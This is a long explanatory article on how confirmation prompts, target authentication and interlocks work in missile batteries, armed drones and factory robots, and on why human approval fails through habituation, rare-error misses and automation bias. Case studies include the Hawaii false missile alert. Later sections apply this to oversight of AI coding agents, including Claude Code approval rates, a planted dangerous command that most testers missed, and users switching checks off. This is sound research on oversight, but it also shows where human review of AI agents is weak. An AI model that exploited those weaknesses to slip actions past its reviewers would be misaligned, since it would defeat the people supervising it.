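# Confirmation prompts, target authentication and interlocks in weapons and robots: what they are for and how they fail

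## What are these safeguards, and what error is each meant to stop?

Machines such as missile batteries, armed drones and assembly-line robot arms can injure or kill, and they do part of their work without a person at the controls. Their designers rely on three main kinds of safeguard. A confirmation step makes the machine wait for a person to approve an action before carrying it out. Target authentication means checking that an object is what the crew takes it to be before anyone uses force against it. An interlock is a hardware or software block that prevents an action until stated conditions are met, such as a gate being closed or a valid code being entered.

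Confirmation prompts, target authentication and interlocks can each stop the same machine, but for different reasons, so a weapon with two of them can still fail in a way the third would have prevented.

### One engagement, from detection to release

Armed forces call the steps leading to an attack a detect-to-engage sequence, or kill chain. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper from the Washington defence think tank CNAS, lists steps that machines have taken over. These include tracking and identifying possible targets, alerting an operator to them, ranking them, timing the shot and steering the munition in the last stage of its flight.

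The radar picks up an object, and software turns the echoes into a track, which is a moving point with a height, speed and heading. The main danger at this stage, called detection, is missing an object.

The next step is identification, which is where the authentication checks are made. The battery sends a coded radio signal, called IFF (identification friend or foe), and equipment on friendly aircraft replies. The crew also compares the track with known flight corridors and watches how the object behaves.

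Then someone with authority decides whether to fire. In a battery with a confirmation step, the screen shows the track, its label and perhaps a recommended action, and the system waits for approval.

After approval, a weapon must still be armed before it can be released. Interlocks apply at the arming stage. The launcher must be in the right mode, the crew must have unlocked it, and a safety device in the missile keeps the warhead from detonating until it senses the forces of a real launch. Only some munitions can receive an order to abort in flight.

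Five different errors can spoil this sequence, and no single check covers them all.

| Error | At the missile battery | Check that addresses it | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unintended action | An operator selects the wrong track or presses the wrong key | Confirmation step | Approval out of habit |
| Wrong identity | The crew takes an airliner for a bomber | Target authentication | A false belief common to all the checks |
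| Unauthorised user | An intruder reaches the console | Interlock that needs a code or key; protection against tampering | Bad judgement by an authorised person |
| Technical fault | A software error sends a firing signal | Interlock that works independently of the faulty part | A fault in the interlock itself |
| Situation changed since approval | A friendly aircraft enters the area | Limits on time and area; a second confirmation; an abort order | A change that no sensor picks up |

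An interlock checks only whether certain conditions are met, so it will permit a shot at an airliner if the code is valid and the mode is right. A confirmation step can catch a wrong identity, but only if the person approving has information besides the label on the screen and time to use it. The wording and placement of the prompt also matter.

People tend to forget that the situation can change after the crew runs its checks, because every check may have worked properly at the time. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. American policy leaves unclear whether the approval covered each tank separately, wherever it went, but it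 does include a general remedy. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which governs such weapons, requires a system that cannot complete an engagement within the limits its commander intended to break off or obtain further input from an operator. A bill before Congress, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), would bar an unmanned weapon that loses its communications from selecting and engaging targets that no authorised operator had already chosen.

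All these checks exist to prevent what the U.S. Department of Defense calls an unintended engagement, which is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets, including unacceptable collateral damage. Read naturally, this definition covers both a slip of the finger and mistaken identity, since a crew that shoots down an airliner meant to hit something else. The department's long list of possible causes includes human error, faulty interaction between person and machine, coding errors, jamming, decoys and situations nobody anticipated.

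### What "multifactor target authentication" means

"Multifactor target authentication" borrows its wording from computer security, where a user logs in with two or more independent proofs of identity, such as a password and a code from a phone. It is not a standard military term, but two established terms cover most of its meaning. The armed forces usually call target authentication "combat identification", which means sorting detected objects into friends, enemies and neutrals. "Positive identification" is a standard of proof that requires reasonable certainty that an object is a lawful target.

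The borrowed phrase can mislead because someone logging in wants the computer to recognise them, while an enemy aircraft will not cooperate. An airliner has no military IFF equipment with which to reply, so silence after an IFF question does not prove that an object is hostile. Interlocks handle proof that the person at the console has the right to fire. This is the part of the problem closest to an ordinary login, and the two military terms do not cover it.

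### The same checks around a factory robot

For a robot arm that loads metal sheets into a press behind a fence, the most important error to prevent is movement while a person is within reach. A switch on the gate, or a curtain of light beams across an opening, detects someone coming in. The system does little to identify what came in. An ordinary light curtain does not distinguish a worker from a trolley, so any broken beam counts as a person.

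When someone opens the gate to a robot cell, the interlock cuts power to the arm or holds it still. Closing the gate should not restart the arm, because someone may still be inside. A worker must first confirm that the cell is empty by looking into it and pressing a reset button outside the fence. A separate start command then sets the arm moving. A key-operated switch keeps untrained staff out of the slower mode that technicians use for programming. The situation can also change after the check, if a colleague walks in before the arm starts. To guard against this, maintenance workers put their own padlocks on the power switch so that nobody else can turn it on while they are inside.

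The robot's designers have a major advantage over the battery's because their machine can nearly always stop safely, with some lost production. If the battery stops while a missile is on its way, the airfield is undefended.

### Who selects the target

How much a confirmation step matters depends on what the machine may do without one. A machine's permission state is the set of actions it may take at a given moment without new human input. The common labels for weapons roughly describe this state.

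The U.S. Department of Defense calls a weapon system autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, though it may find, track and rank potential targets by itself. A specific group could be one particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a given model. CNAS distinguishes the two types by whether a person chooses the target before activating the weapon or the weapon selects it afterward. These definitions may change, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days from June to issue an updated directive.

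Another set of terms describes the person's role. A machine with a human in the loop acts only after a person approves, while one with a human on the loop acts unless a supervising person stops it. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief adds a human out of the loop, for systems that apply force with neither approval nor supervision. Just Security roughly equates "in the loop" with semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" with what the Pentagon calls operator-supervised autonomous weapons. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) cautions that the loop terms are not universally agreed legal categories. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that US policy does not require a human in the loop.

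If an operator in the loop does nothing, perhaps because they are distracted, the missile is not launched, whereas if an operator on the loop does nothing, it is. The same hardware can often work either way. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) describes the American Patriot air-defence system as having a manual mode, in which the operator engages the target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system does. Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final call on each engagement. To tell which kind of weapon a given drone is, one therefore has to know the crew's orders as well as the drone's specifications.

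States have had trouble drawing the same line. In September 2026 a United Nations expert group agreed on a working description of a lethal autonomous weapon system, which EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) examines phrase by phrase. The main test is whether a system can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, the chair recorded an understanding that distinguishes a formation the attackers have picked out themselves from a class of objects within which the system chooses. Only a weapon that chooses within a class is autonomous under the description.

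A person can choose the place to attack while software chooses the target. In Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, Russian operators reportedly directed a drone towards a petrol station, and its onboard software then selected the object to hit, apparently some propane tanks. The strike killed three civilians.

Decision-support systems recommend targets or actions and leave the decision to a person. Blanchard and Bruun divide military targeting into four phases: setting goals, developing lists of targets, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons act only in the third phase, but decision-support software is reportedly already used in the second, so it can shape a decision well before any radar detects anything. By the time an operator is asked to confirm a target, the name or building on the screen may have a long history that the operator never sees.

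### False alarms, misses and automation bias

An identification check can make two kinds of error. In Blanchard and Bruun's example, a false positive is a civilian whom the system identifies as a combatant. A false negative is a real threat that the system misses. Both terms depend on what the system is meant to detect, which causes some confusion between fields. The light curtain in the factory is meant to detect people, so a false positive stops the machine needlessly and a false negative can let it crush someone. The battery is meant to detect enemies, so a false positive can lead it to kill bystanders.

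A false positive in an autonomous weapon leads straight to an attack unless something intervenes, whereas in a decision-support system a person must first accept the error and act on it. The reason for the human check is that this person may catch the error. The main worry is automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. It can lead to a commission error, in which the person acts on wrong advice. For example, the screen labels an airliner hostile and the operator approves the shot. It can also lead to an omission error, in which the person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. For example, the software never flags an incoming drone, and the operator doesn't look at the raw radar picture, where it was visible. The opposite fault, algorithm aversion, is rejecting machine advice that is better than one's own judgement.

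The person can be the less reliable part of this pair. CNAS cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan in which misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused, and human operators made most of those misidentifications. An accurate machine could have prevented some of these errors if the operators had believed it.

### Wrongful action against failure to act

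Every added check makes a wrongful action less likely and a failure to act in time more likely. The Pentagon's directive reflects this trade-off by defining minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission, not as "never engaging targets".

A little arithmetic shows how the exchange works. Suppose the battery fires only if every check agrees, that each check wrongly passes a fraction *a* of harmless objects and rightly passes a fraction *b* of hostile ones, and that the checks err independently. With *n* checks the battery fires on *aⁿ* of the harmless objects and misses 1 − *bⁿ* of the hostile ones. For *a* = 0.10 and *b* = 0.95, which are invented figures, the results are these:

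| Checks | Harmless objects fired on | Hostile objects missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 2 | 1% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 14.3% |

The second check prevents wrongful shots at nine of every hundred harmless objects but lets through about five more of every hundred hostile ones. The third prevents not quite one more wrongful shot and lets through another four or five hostile objects. If harmless and hostile objects turn up equally often, the third check is worth having only where shooting a harmless object is at least five times as bad as letting a hostile one through. That may well be the case near a busy civilian airway, but probably isn't for a warship under missile attack in empty sea.

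Checks that delay a shot can stop a defender from firing in time. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 20 kilometres in 67 seconds, so three checks of 25 seconds each would finish too late. An article in The Cipher Brief makes this argument about Ukraine's Octopus interceptor, a drone built to destroy incoming Russian drones without a person approving each intercept. It argues that in a mass attack, waiting for approval every time can lead to more civilian and military deaths than letting a supervised system fire under rules set beforehand. The argument is strongest for defence against uncrewed objects, where a mistaken shot is least likely to kill anyone.

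American planners have also made the opposite trade-off. CNAS describes LOCAAS, a small munition that could fly about 70 miles and search 62 square miles for missile launchers matching its library of approved targets. It passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they judged the risk of unintended engagements too high as the search grew longer or wider. A data link could have let an operator confirm targets, but it would have cost more and given an enemy a new weakness to attack.

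The table above also assumes that the checks err independently, which is often untrue in real systems. In a common-cause failure, one fault or false belief defeats several checks at once. For example, if the software's recommendation and the operator's screen both rely on the same wrong track label, the operator's check adds almost no protection but still takes up the crew's time.

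## What can a confirmation prompt catch, and why do people click through it?

Even an operator with good independent information may not use it when asked for approval. Whether they do depends partly on the form of the confirmation step, especially what happens if they do nothing.

### The main forms

| Form | What the person sees | What happens if they do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no prompt | A question about an action they have just started | The action does not go ahead |
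| Separate arm and fire actions | Two different controls, often with a light that shows when the weapon is armed | The weapon does not fire |
| Two-person approval | The same request, in front of two people who each have their own key or login | The action does not go ahead, even if the other person approves |
| Consent before action | An action that the machine proposes, with options to approve or reject it | The machine waits |
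| Veto window | A notice of what the machine is about to do, usually with a countdown | The machine acts when the time runs out |

When a yes/no prompt appears, the person has already chosen the action and only has to check that they meant it. A request for consent can look identical on a screen, but the machine has chosen the action, so the person must judge a proposal they did not make, which takes longer and requires more information. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, long required this kind of consent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that by default users had to approve each command and file change before the agent carried it out.

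Separate arm and fire actions prevent a single knock or wrong key from firing the weapon, without a confirmation prompt. The crew has to make two different movements, such as turning a switch under a cover and then pressing a button elsewhere. A crew that expects an attack may arm the weapon early and leave it armed, and then one movement is enough to fire it.

Two-person approval guards against one person's error or malice, but only if the second person makes their own judgement instead of trusting the first.

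A veto window puts the operator on the loop, meaning that the system proceeds unless the operator objects. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, notes that the interface is the only link between a remote operator's senses and an uncrewed system. If the screen does not show that a bus has driven into the target area, the operator has no reason to use the veto.

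### Slips and mistakes

Psychologists who study human error distinguish slips from mistakes. A slip is doing something one did not intend, such as selecting track 41 on a radar screen when one meant to select track 14. A mistake is intending the wrong thing and then doing it correctly. An operator who selects track 14 believing it is a bomber, when it is an airliner, has made a mistake.

Suppose an operator means to engage track 14 but enters 41. A prompt that reads "Engage track 41?" gives them a chance to see the wrong number and cancel. If an operator instead chooses track 14 because they wrongly believe it is the right target, the prompt reads "Engage track 14?", which is what they expected, and they approve. A prompt can stop a mistake only if it gives the person new information or goes to someone who does not share the false belief.

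Prompts do not catch every slip. Someone who selects the wrong file may still confirm the deletion, because they are sure they want to delete a file and the prompt does not make them check which one. With practice, selecting and confirming can also merge into a single movement, so that the person confirms before reading anything.

### The Hawaii missile alert

On the morning of 13 January 2018, phones, televisions and radios across Hawaii carried a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile, which said that this was not a drill. The state's governor at first said that an employee had pushed the wrong button, which would have been a slip. The next day the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American communications, said that the state had lacked reasonable safeguards, according to Fortune's *FCC Chair Says Hawaii Lacked ‘Reasonable Safeguards’ to Prevent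 False Missile Alert* (2018). FCC investigators then found that the worker had mistaken a drill for a real attack, rather than accidentally picking the wrong alert from a menu (MPR News, 2018).

According to an FCC attorney, Wiley (2018), in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*, the night shift's supervisor phoned the day shift's warning officers at 8:05 a.m., pretended to be the US military's Pacific Command, and played a recording. The recording began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but the middle contained the text of a real alert, including "this is not a drill", contrary to the agency's script for drills. Three officers heard it over a speakerphone. The day shift's supervisor had misunderstood which shift the drill was for and was not there to oversee it.

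The officer at the alert terminal later wrote that they had heard "this is not a drill" but not "exercise". At 8:07 they chose the live missile alert from a menu that listed live and test alerts together. A prompt appeared with the words "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" The officer believed that a missile was coming, so they clicked yes.

The prompt would also have been a poor defence against a slip. Its wording was the same for tests and live alerts, and it did not repeat the text of the message, so an officer who meant to send a test but clicked the wrong menu item would have seen the same question as in every drill.

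The officer refused to speak to the FCC, so Wiley did not rule out that they had recognised the drill and sent the live alert by accident. The officer's accurate memory of the words "this is not a drill" counted in their favour. In its final report in April, the FCC accepted that the officer had believed the threat was real, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error* (2018).

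The watch centre learned of the error at 8:08, when the officer's own phone sounded the alarm. At 8:12 the agency cancelled the alert, which stopped equipment from repeating it but did not remove the message from anyone's phone or tell the public that they were safe. The first public notice of a false alarm went out on social media at 8:20, 13 minutes after the alert, according to the FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* (2018). Nobody had prepared a correction for the alert system itself. Staff met at 8:27 to discuss one, consulted the federal emergency agency at 8:30 and sent the correction at 8:45, 38 minutes after the alert.

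A second person's approval would probably have stopped Hawaii's false missile alert, which the confirmation prompt failed to do. McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, told a Senate hearing on behalf of the FCC that it would have prevented the alert, since only the sender thought the attack was real. This is persuasive because the other officers had heard the word "exercise" in the recording. Without that word, all three might have thought the attack was real, and a second approval would not have stopped the alert. Hawaii's emergency management agency now requires two officers to approve every alert and test.

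### A simple model

For a prompt to stop an error, the person has to look at the request, notice that something is wrong and refuse in time. The chance that all of this happens is a product:

P(error stopped) = P(the person looks) × P(notices the error, having looked) × P(refuses in time, having noticed)

Suppose an operator properly checks half of the requests, notices 60% of the errors in those, and refuses in time in 80% of the cases where they notice. The prompt then stops about a quarter of the errors (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.24), although none of the three figures looks disastrous by itself. These figures are made up for illustration.

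Even if the operator looked at every request, the prompt would stop only 48% of the errors, up from 24%. Giving the operator unlimited time to refuse, with everything else unchanged, would raise the figure from 24% to 30%. Adding a second approver with the same abilities, whose refusal also stops the action, would stop about 42% (1 − 0.76²) if the two people err independently. If they see the same screen and hold the same beliefs, the figure is closer to 24%. It may fall below that if each assumes the other is checking carefully.

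The officer in Hawaii may well have read the prompt, but had almost no chance of noticing the error because nothing on the screen contradicted what they believed.

### Habituation

Much of the evidence on whether people keep looking at prompts comes from research on computer security warnings. Habituation, the weakening of a response to something repeated, can set in almost at once. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* that activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning.

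In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues tested whether behaviour changes as well. Each weekday for three weeks, 102 students downloaded and ranked three apps from an app store the researchers secretly ran. Before each download, a warning listed what the app would be allowed to do. The students had passed a quiz on four permissions they had to refuse, such as deleting their photos or charging purchases to their credit card. They also knew they might lose course credit if they reviewed too many apps with these permissions.

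The students saw 7,248 warnings, of which 2,695 listed a forbidden permission. They rejected 87% of the risky apps at the start and 64% after three weeks. The rate fell to 55% among students whose warning always looked the same, but only to 76% among those for whom the researchers kept changing its colours, layout or animation.

Both groups had the same task and incentives, so the gap of 21 percentage points is good evidence that a familiar appearance makes people stop reading. The smaller fall in the second group is harder to interpret. Those students may have become used to the changing warnings too, grown tired of the task, or concluded after many days in which nothing bad happened that the forbidden apps were harmless. Fewer than five warnings a day produced these effects, and attention partly recovered after a day without any.

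In *Harder to Ignore?*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues had people dismiss the same pop-up repeatedly, then changed a line of its text. After heavy repetition, the share of people who responded to the change was a third of what it was after little repetition. Two designs that forced people to interact with the text did not lose their effect with repetition.

Other messages can also make people pay less attention to a confirmation prompt. *The Fog of Warnings* describes three experiments in which habituation to ordinary notifications carried over to security warnings, and suggests that this can happen even when people know the difference between them. A console that beeps for every routine status report may therefore make operators less attentive to a confirmation prompt. Operators of the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, had become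 used to dismissing its frequent error messages.

People also pay less attention to messages that interrupt them. In figures Anthony Vance showed at a USENIX conference, people disregarded 80% of the security messages that arrived while they were busy, for example typing or watching a video, and 36% of those that arrived at quieter moments. The crew of a battery under attack receives requests for approval when it is busiest.

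However, people do not click through every warning. Akhawe and Felt's *Alice in Warningland* analysed more than 25 million warnings shown to Firefox and Chrome users during ordinary browsing. Users continued past a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. For warnings about a website's encrypted connection, they continued a third of the time in Firefox and 70% of the time in Chrome, according to Dark Reading's *Chrome Users More Likely To Ignore Security Warnings*.

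The comparison shows that the rate at which people ignore warnings varies, but it does not prove that design caused the gap, because the two browsers also have different users. Some people who continued may have been right to, since a harmless but badly configured site can trigger a connection warning. Heeding a browser warning is also a minor inconvenience, because another website will often do, whereas an operator who refuses to engage a track may let a real missile through.

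### Rare errors

People also miss problems in the requests they do examine, and they miss a larger share when problems are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) demonstrated it in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, where people searched pictures for an object that was rarely present. Later experiments have found that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when a tenth of the images or fewer contain one, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

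People miss very rare targets even more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Training does not eliminate the low-prevalence effect, which is the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the effect in radiologists and airport screeners, and others in which drivers overlooked rare hazards.

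Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. An early explanation was that people who rarely find a target become biased towards answering "nothing there". Eye-tracking studies later showed that people often fail to look directly at a rare target, and are more likely to dismiss it as harmless when they do.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, offer a third account. They analysed 1,420 searches by each of 60 people for a letter T among letter Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the searches for one group and in 50% for the other. After a quarter of the searches, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the task. People missed more of the rare targets, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the difference. This rests on people's own reports of where their thoughts were,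 but if it is right, people often miss rare targets because they are thinking about something else.

Some misses in these experiments are slips. In simple displays, people who could correct their last answer caught many of their own errors, because they knew they had pressed the "nothing there" key too quickly. With realistic X-ray images of luggage, being able to correct answers did not remove the effect. Asking those searchers "are you sure?" would have done little good, since many had presumably never recognised the dangerous item.

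Wolfe and other researchers tried seven changes to the task, including slower responses and two people searching together. The only change that helped people find more rare targets was short bursts of searching in which targets were common and searchers learned whether they had been right, but it also produced more false alarms. The results matter for two-person approval because searching in pairs did not help people find more rare targets.

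An approval request differs from these puzzles because the operator usually knows where on the screen to look. In both, though, the right answer stays the same through a long run of cases. A crew may approve hundreds of sound requests before it meets a bad one.

### Refusing in time

An operator who notices an error still needs time to act on it. In a ten-second veto window, an operator might need four seconds to turn to the screen, five to understand the notice and two to press the button. The machine would then act one second before the operator could stop it, even though the operator did everything right. A machine that requires consent before acting would wait for the operator, but an incoming missile would keep approaching during the delay.

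Even a person who has time may freeze. After the Hawaii alert, a superior told the employee to send the cancellation. According to DW's *Top officials resign after false missile alert in Hawaii*, a state investigation found that the employee "just sat there and didn't respond", and a colleague had to take over the computer.

### What approval rates show

Armies seldom publish how often their operators approve a machine's requests, but Anthropic has done so for its agent, Claude Code. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests but reject 39% of its plans for whole tasks.

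An approval rate of 97% does not by itself prove carelessness. If 3 in every 100 requests are dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 97%, but so does a reviewer who rejects 3 in 100 at random and therefore lets through 97% of the dangerous ones. Anthropic acknowledges that most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands. Users reject plans more often, so they do push back in some settings, but people reject plans for many reasons besides danger, such as preferring another approach.

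Anthropic had a research vendor test how well people check permission requests, using 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% caught the command when it came early in the session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

In the model, 13.6% is the product of all three chances. The testers had no deadline and the command was plainly dangerous, so the lowest of the three was probably the chance that a tester looked. The drop from 17% to 5% fits habituation, but it could also be partly because testers who got through 50 requests were hastier from the start.

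The testers may have been less careful than real users because they were working in a test environment with no projects of their own to lose, or more careful because they knew someone was evaluating them. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the result, since it was replacing most of these prompts with an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands.

The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) gives reasons for such results other than laziness. The user of an AI agent is trying to finish a task and supervise the agent at the same time. Each request interrupts the task, and the information needed to judge the request may be scattered through long records that the agent produces faster than anyone can read. The user may therefore look at the request and still have no realistic chance of noticing an error.

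Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point either turned off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer directly. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. The 97% figure therefore covers only the requests that people still allow the agent to make.

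## How often do operators follow wrong machine advice in experiments?

Approval rates from everyday use do not show how often people accept bad advice, so experimenters plant errors in a machine's advice and count how often people follow them. The rates range from two in three among students in one experiment to about one in twelve among army cadets in another. Much of that range comes from differences in the tasks the experimenters set.

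### Simulated flight

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the founding experiment in 1999 as *Does Automation Bias Decision-making?* Skitka describes it in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button when their aircraft passed certain points on a map, and watched a set of gauges. If a gauge entered its red zone, they had ten seconds to press the right button.

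Half the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned them that the aid was sometimes wrong but the gauges and map were always correct. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six that needed a response and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

Students with the aid missed 41% of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 3% of them. Both groups had the same gauges and map to watch, so ordinary inattention cannot explain the gap. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65% of the time, although the gauges or map contradicted it. Only one student followed none of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all of them.

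Even so, the aided students did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for the unaided students. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events the aid handled properly and about 6 fewer on the 12 it got wrong. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) likewise note in *Automation bias* that most research on medical decision aids shows better overall performance, alongside new errors that often go unrecognised.

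The aid was correct on 88 events, so connecting it directly to the buttons would have produced almost the same score as having a student check it. A student who trusted the instruments could have scored 100.

On average, the students underrated the aid, guessing that it announced 81% of events when the true figure was 94%, but they followed it anyway. Those who felt that it took over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds, perhaps because they no longer saw checking as their job.

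Pilots also followed wrong machine advice in a simulator experiment described in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Before a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, the experimenters reminded the pilots of five signs besides the fire message that could confirm an engine fire. During the flight a false fire message appeared, and nearly all the pilots shut down the engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs, it would be safer to leave the engine running. People's statements about how they rely on a machine are therefore weak evidence of how they will act.

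Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs and found that the pairs missed unannounced events and followed wrong instructions about as often as the students working alone. The second member of each pair also had to solve multiplication problems, to simulate a co-pilot's other duties, so a partner with no other task might have caught more errors.

### Aids for identifying targets

Cummings (2004), in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems*, extended the concern to military command. Cummings argued that people who see a computer's solution tend to stop looking for evidence against it, and that time pressure can make this worse.

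Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) studied a simulated identification aid mounted on a rifle. Such a device works like an aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) system. Equipment on friendly soldiers' helmets replies to it, and it reports "unknown" if it gets no reply.

How much a soldier deciding whether to fire should rely on an "unknown" reading depends on how often the device fails and who is nearby. Suppose the device gets no reply from one friend in five. If 50 of every 100 figures are friends and 50 are enemies, 10 friends and 50 enemies show up as unknown, so about 17% of the unknowns are friends. If 80 are friends and 20 are enemies, 16 friends and 20 enemies show up as unknown, and the share of friends rises to 44%.

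Wang and colleagues compared how readily people fired with and without the aid. Participants adjusted how readily they fired more appropriately when they knew the aid's reliability than when they had to work it out. Some misplaced reliance therefore comes from not knowing how often the aid is wrong. But Skitka's students followed the aid even though they knew that the gauges were better evidence.

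*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* describes an earlier experiment in which soldiers used a similar device while firing live rounds. Twelve military police wore goggles that dimmed their view to different degrees and used an aid that was either 100% or 60% reliable. Both the goggles and the aid's reliability had a significant effect. Twelve soldiers are enough to detect a large effect of this kind but too few to establish how often soldiers in general would follow a wrong identification.

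### Why people check a reliable aid less

*Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017), a review of 40 studies, reported that people made more errors from relying too much on automation when its accuracy was consistently high than when it varied.

A rough calculation shows why. Let *e* be the chance that the aid is wrong, *d* the chance that a check would reveal the error, *L* the loss from acting on it and *c* the cost of checking in time and effort. Checking is worthwhile when

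*e* × *d* × *L* > *c*

If a check reveals 60% of errors and the harm from a mistake is 100 times as great as the effort of a check, checking is worthwhile only when the aid is wrong more than about 1.7% of the time. A person who stops checking an aid that is wrong less often than that may therefore be acting sensibly. At a missile battery, the harm from a mistake is so great that checking is nearly always worthwhile if there is time, but the operator feels the effort of every check and may never experience the harm.

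An operator who follows a larger share of an aid's wrong advice can still take fewer bad actions if the aid is wrong less often. In an invented example, one aid is wrong in 10 cases out of 100 and its operator follows 40% of the wrong advice, which leads to four bad actions. A better aid is wrong in one case out of 100 and its operator follows 80% of the wrong advice, which leads to an average of 0.8 bad actions. Automation bias is therefore a poor argument for choosing a worse aid, but a better argument against counting the operator as a second safeguard.

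The comparison in Lyell and Coiera's review also mixes differences in accuracy with differences in consistency. An aid whose accuracy varies is less accurate some of the time, and those periods remind people that it can fail. Consistency may reduce people's vigilance as much as accuracy does.

Lyell and Coiera found automation bias in people doing a single task, although many researchers had believed it appeared only when people were juggling several, as Skitka's students were. The single tasks were typically diagnoses in which the advice was complicated to check, and Lyell and Coiera suggested that mental load was the common factor. However, in the experiment described in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, neither harder tasks nor interruptions changed the number of these errors. Correct alerts in the same experiment greatly reduced prescribing mistakes. The evidence is weaker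 than the number of studies suggests, because few of the 40 reported whether the errors were significantly more common than in an unaided group.

Experience only partly protects operators from following wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

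*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which doctors using a state-of-the-art language model also showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses.

### Aircraft identification by the public and by cadets

Until recently, few of these experiments involved military decisions, and most had small samples. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan, on an aircraft-identification task.

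Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and some of the features hidden. In most rounds they then received advice labeled as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. They were told that each adviser either had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained. The advice was right or wrong at random.

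People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the predicted rate of switching varied with people's background in AI, meaning their knowledge of it, familiarity with it and experience of using it. The rate was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a case of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

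The curve shows willingness to switch answers, which is only sometimes an error, since an aid is meant to move people from wrong answers to right ones. Participants correctly identified an average of only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing, so taking advice was often reasonable. The curve's fall at the top of the scale is based on relatively few people, because three-quarters of participants were in roughly the bottom third.

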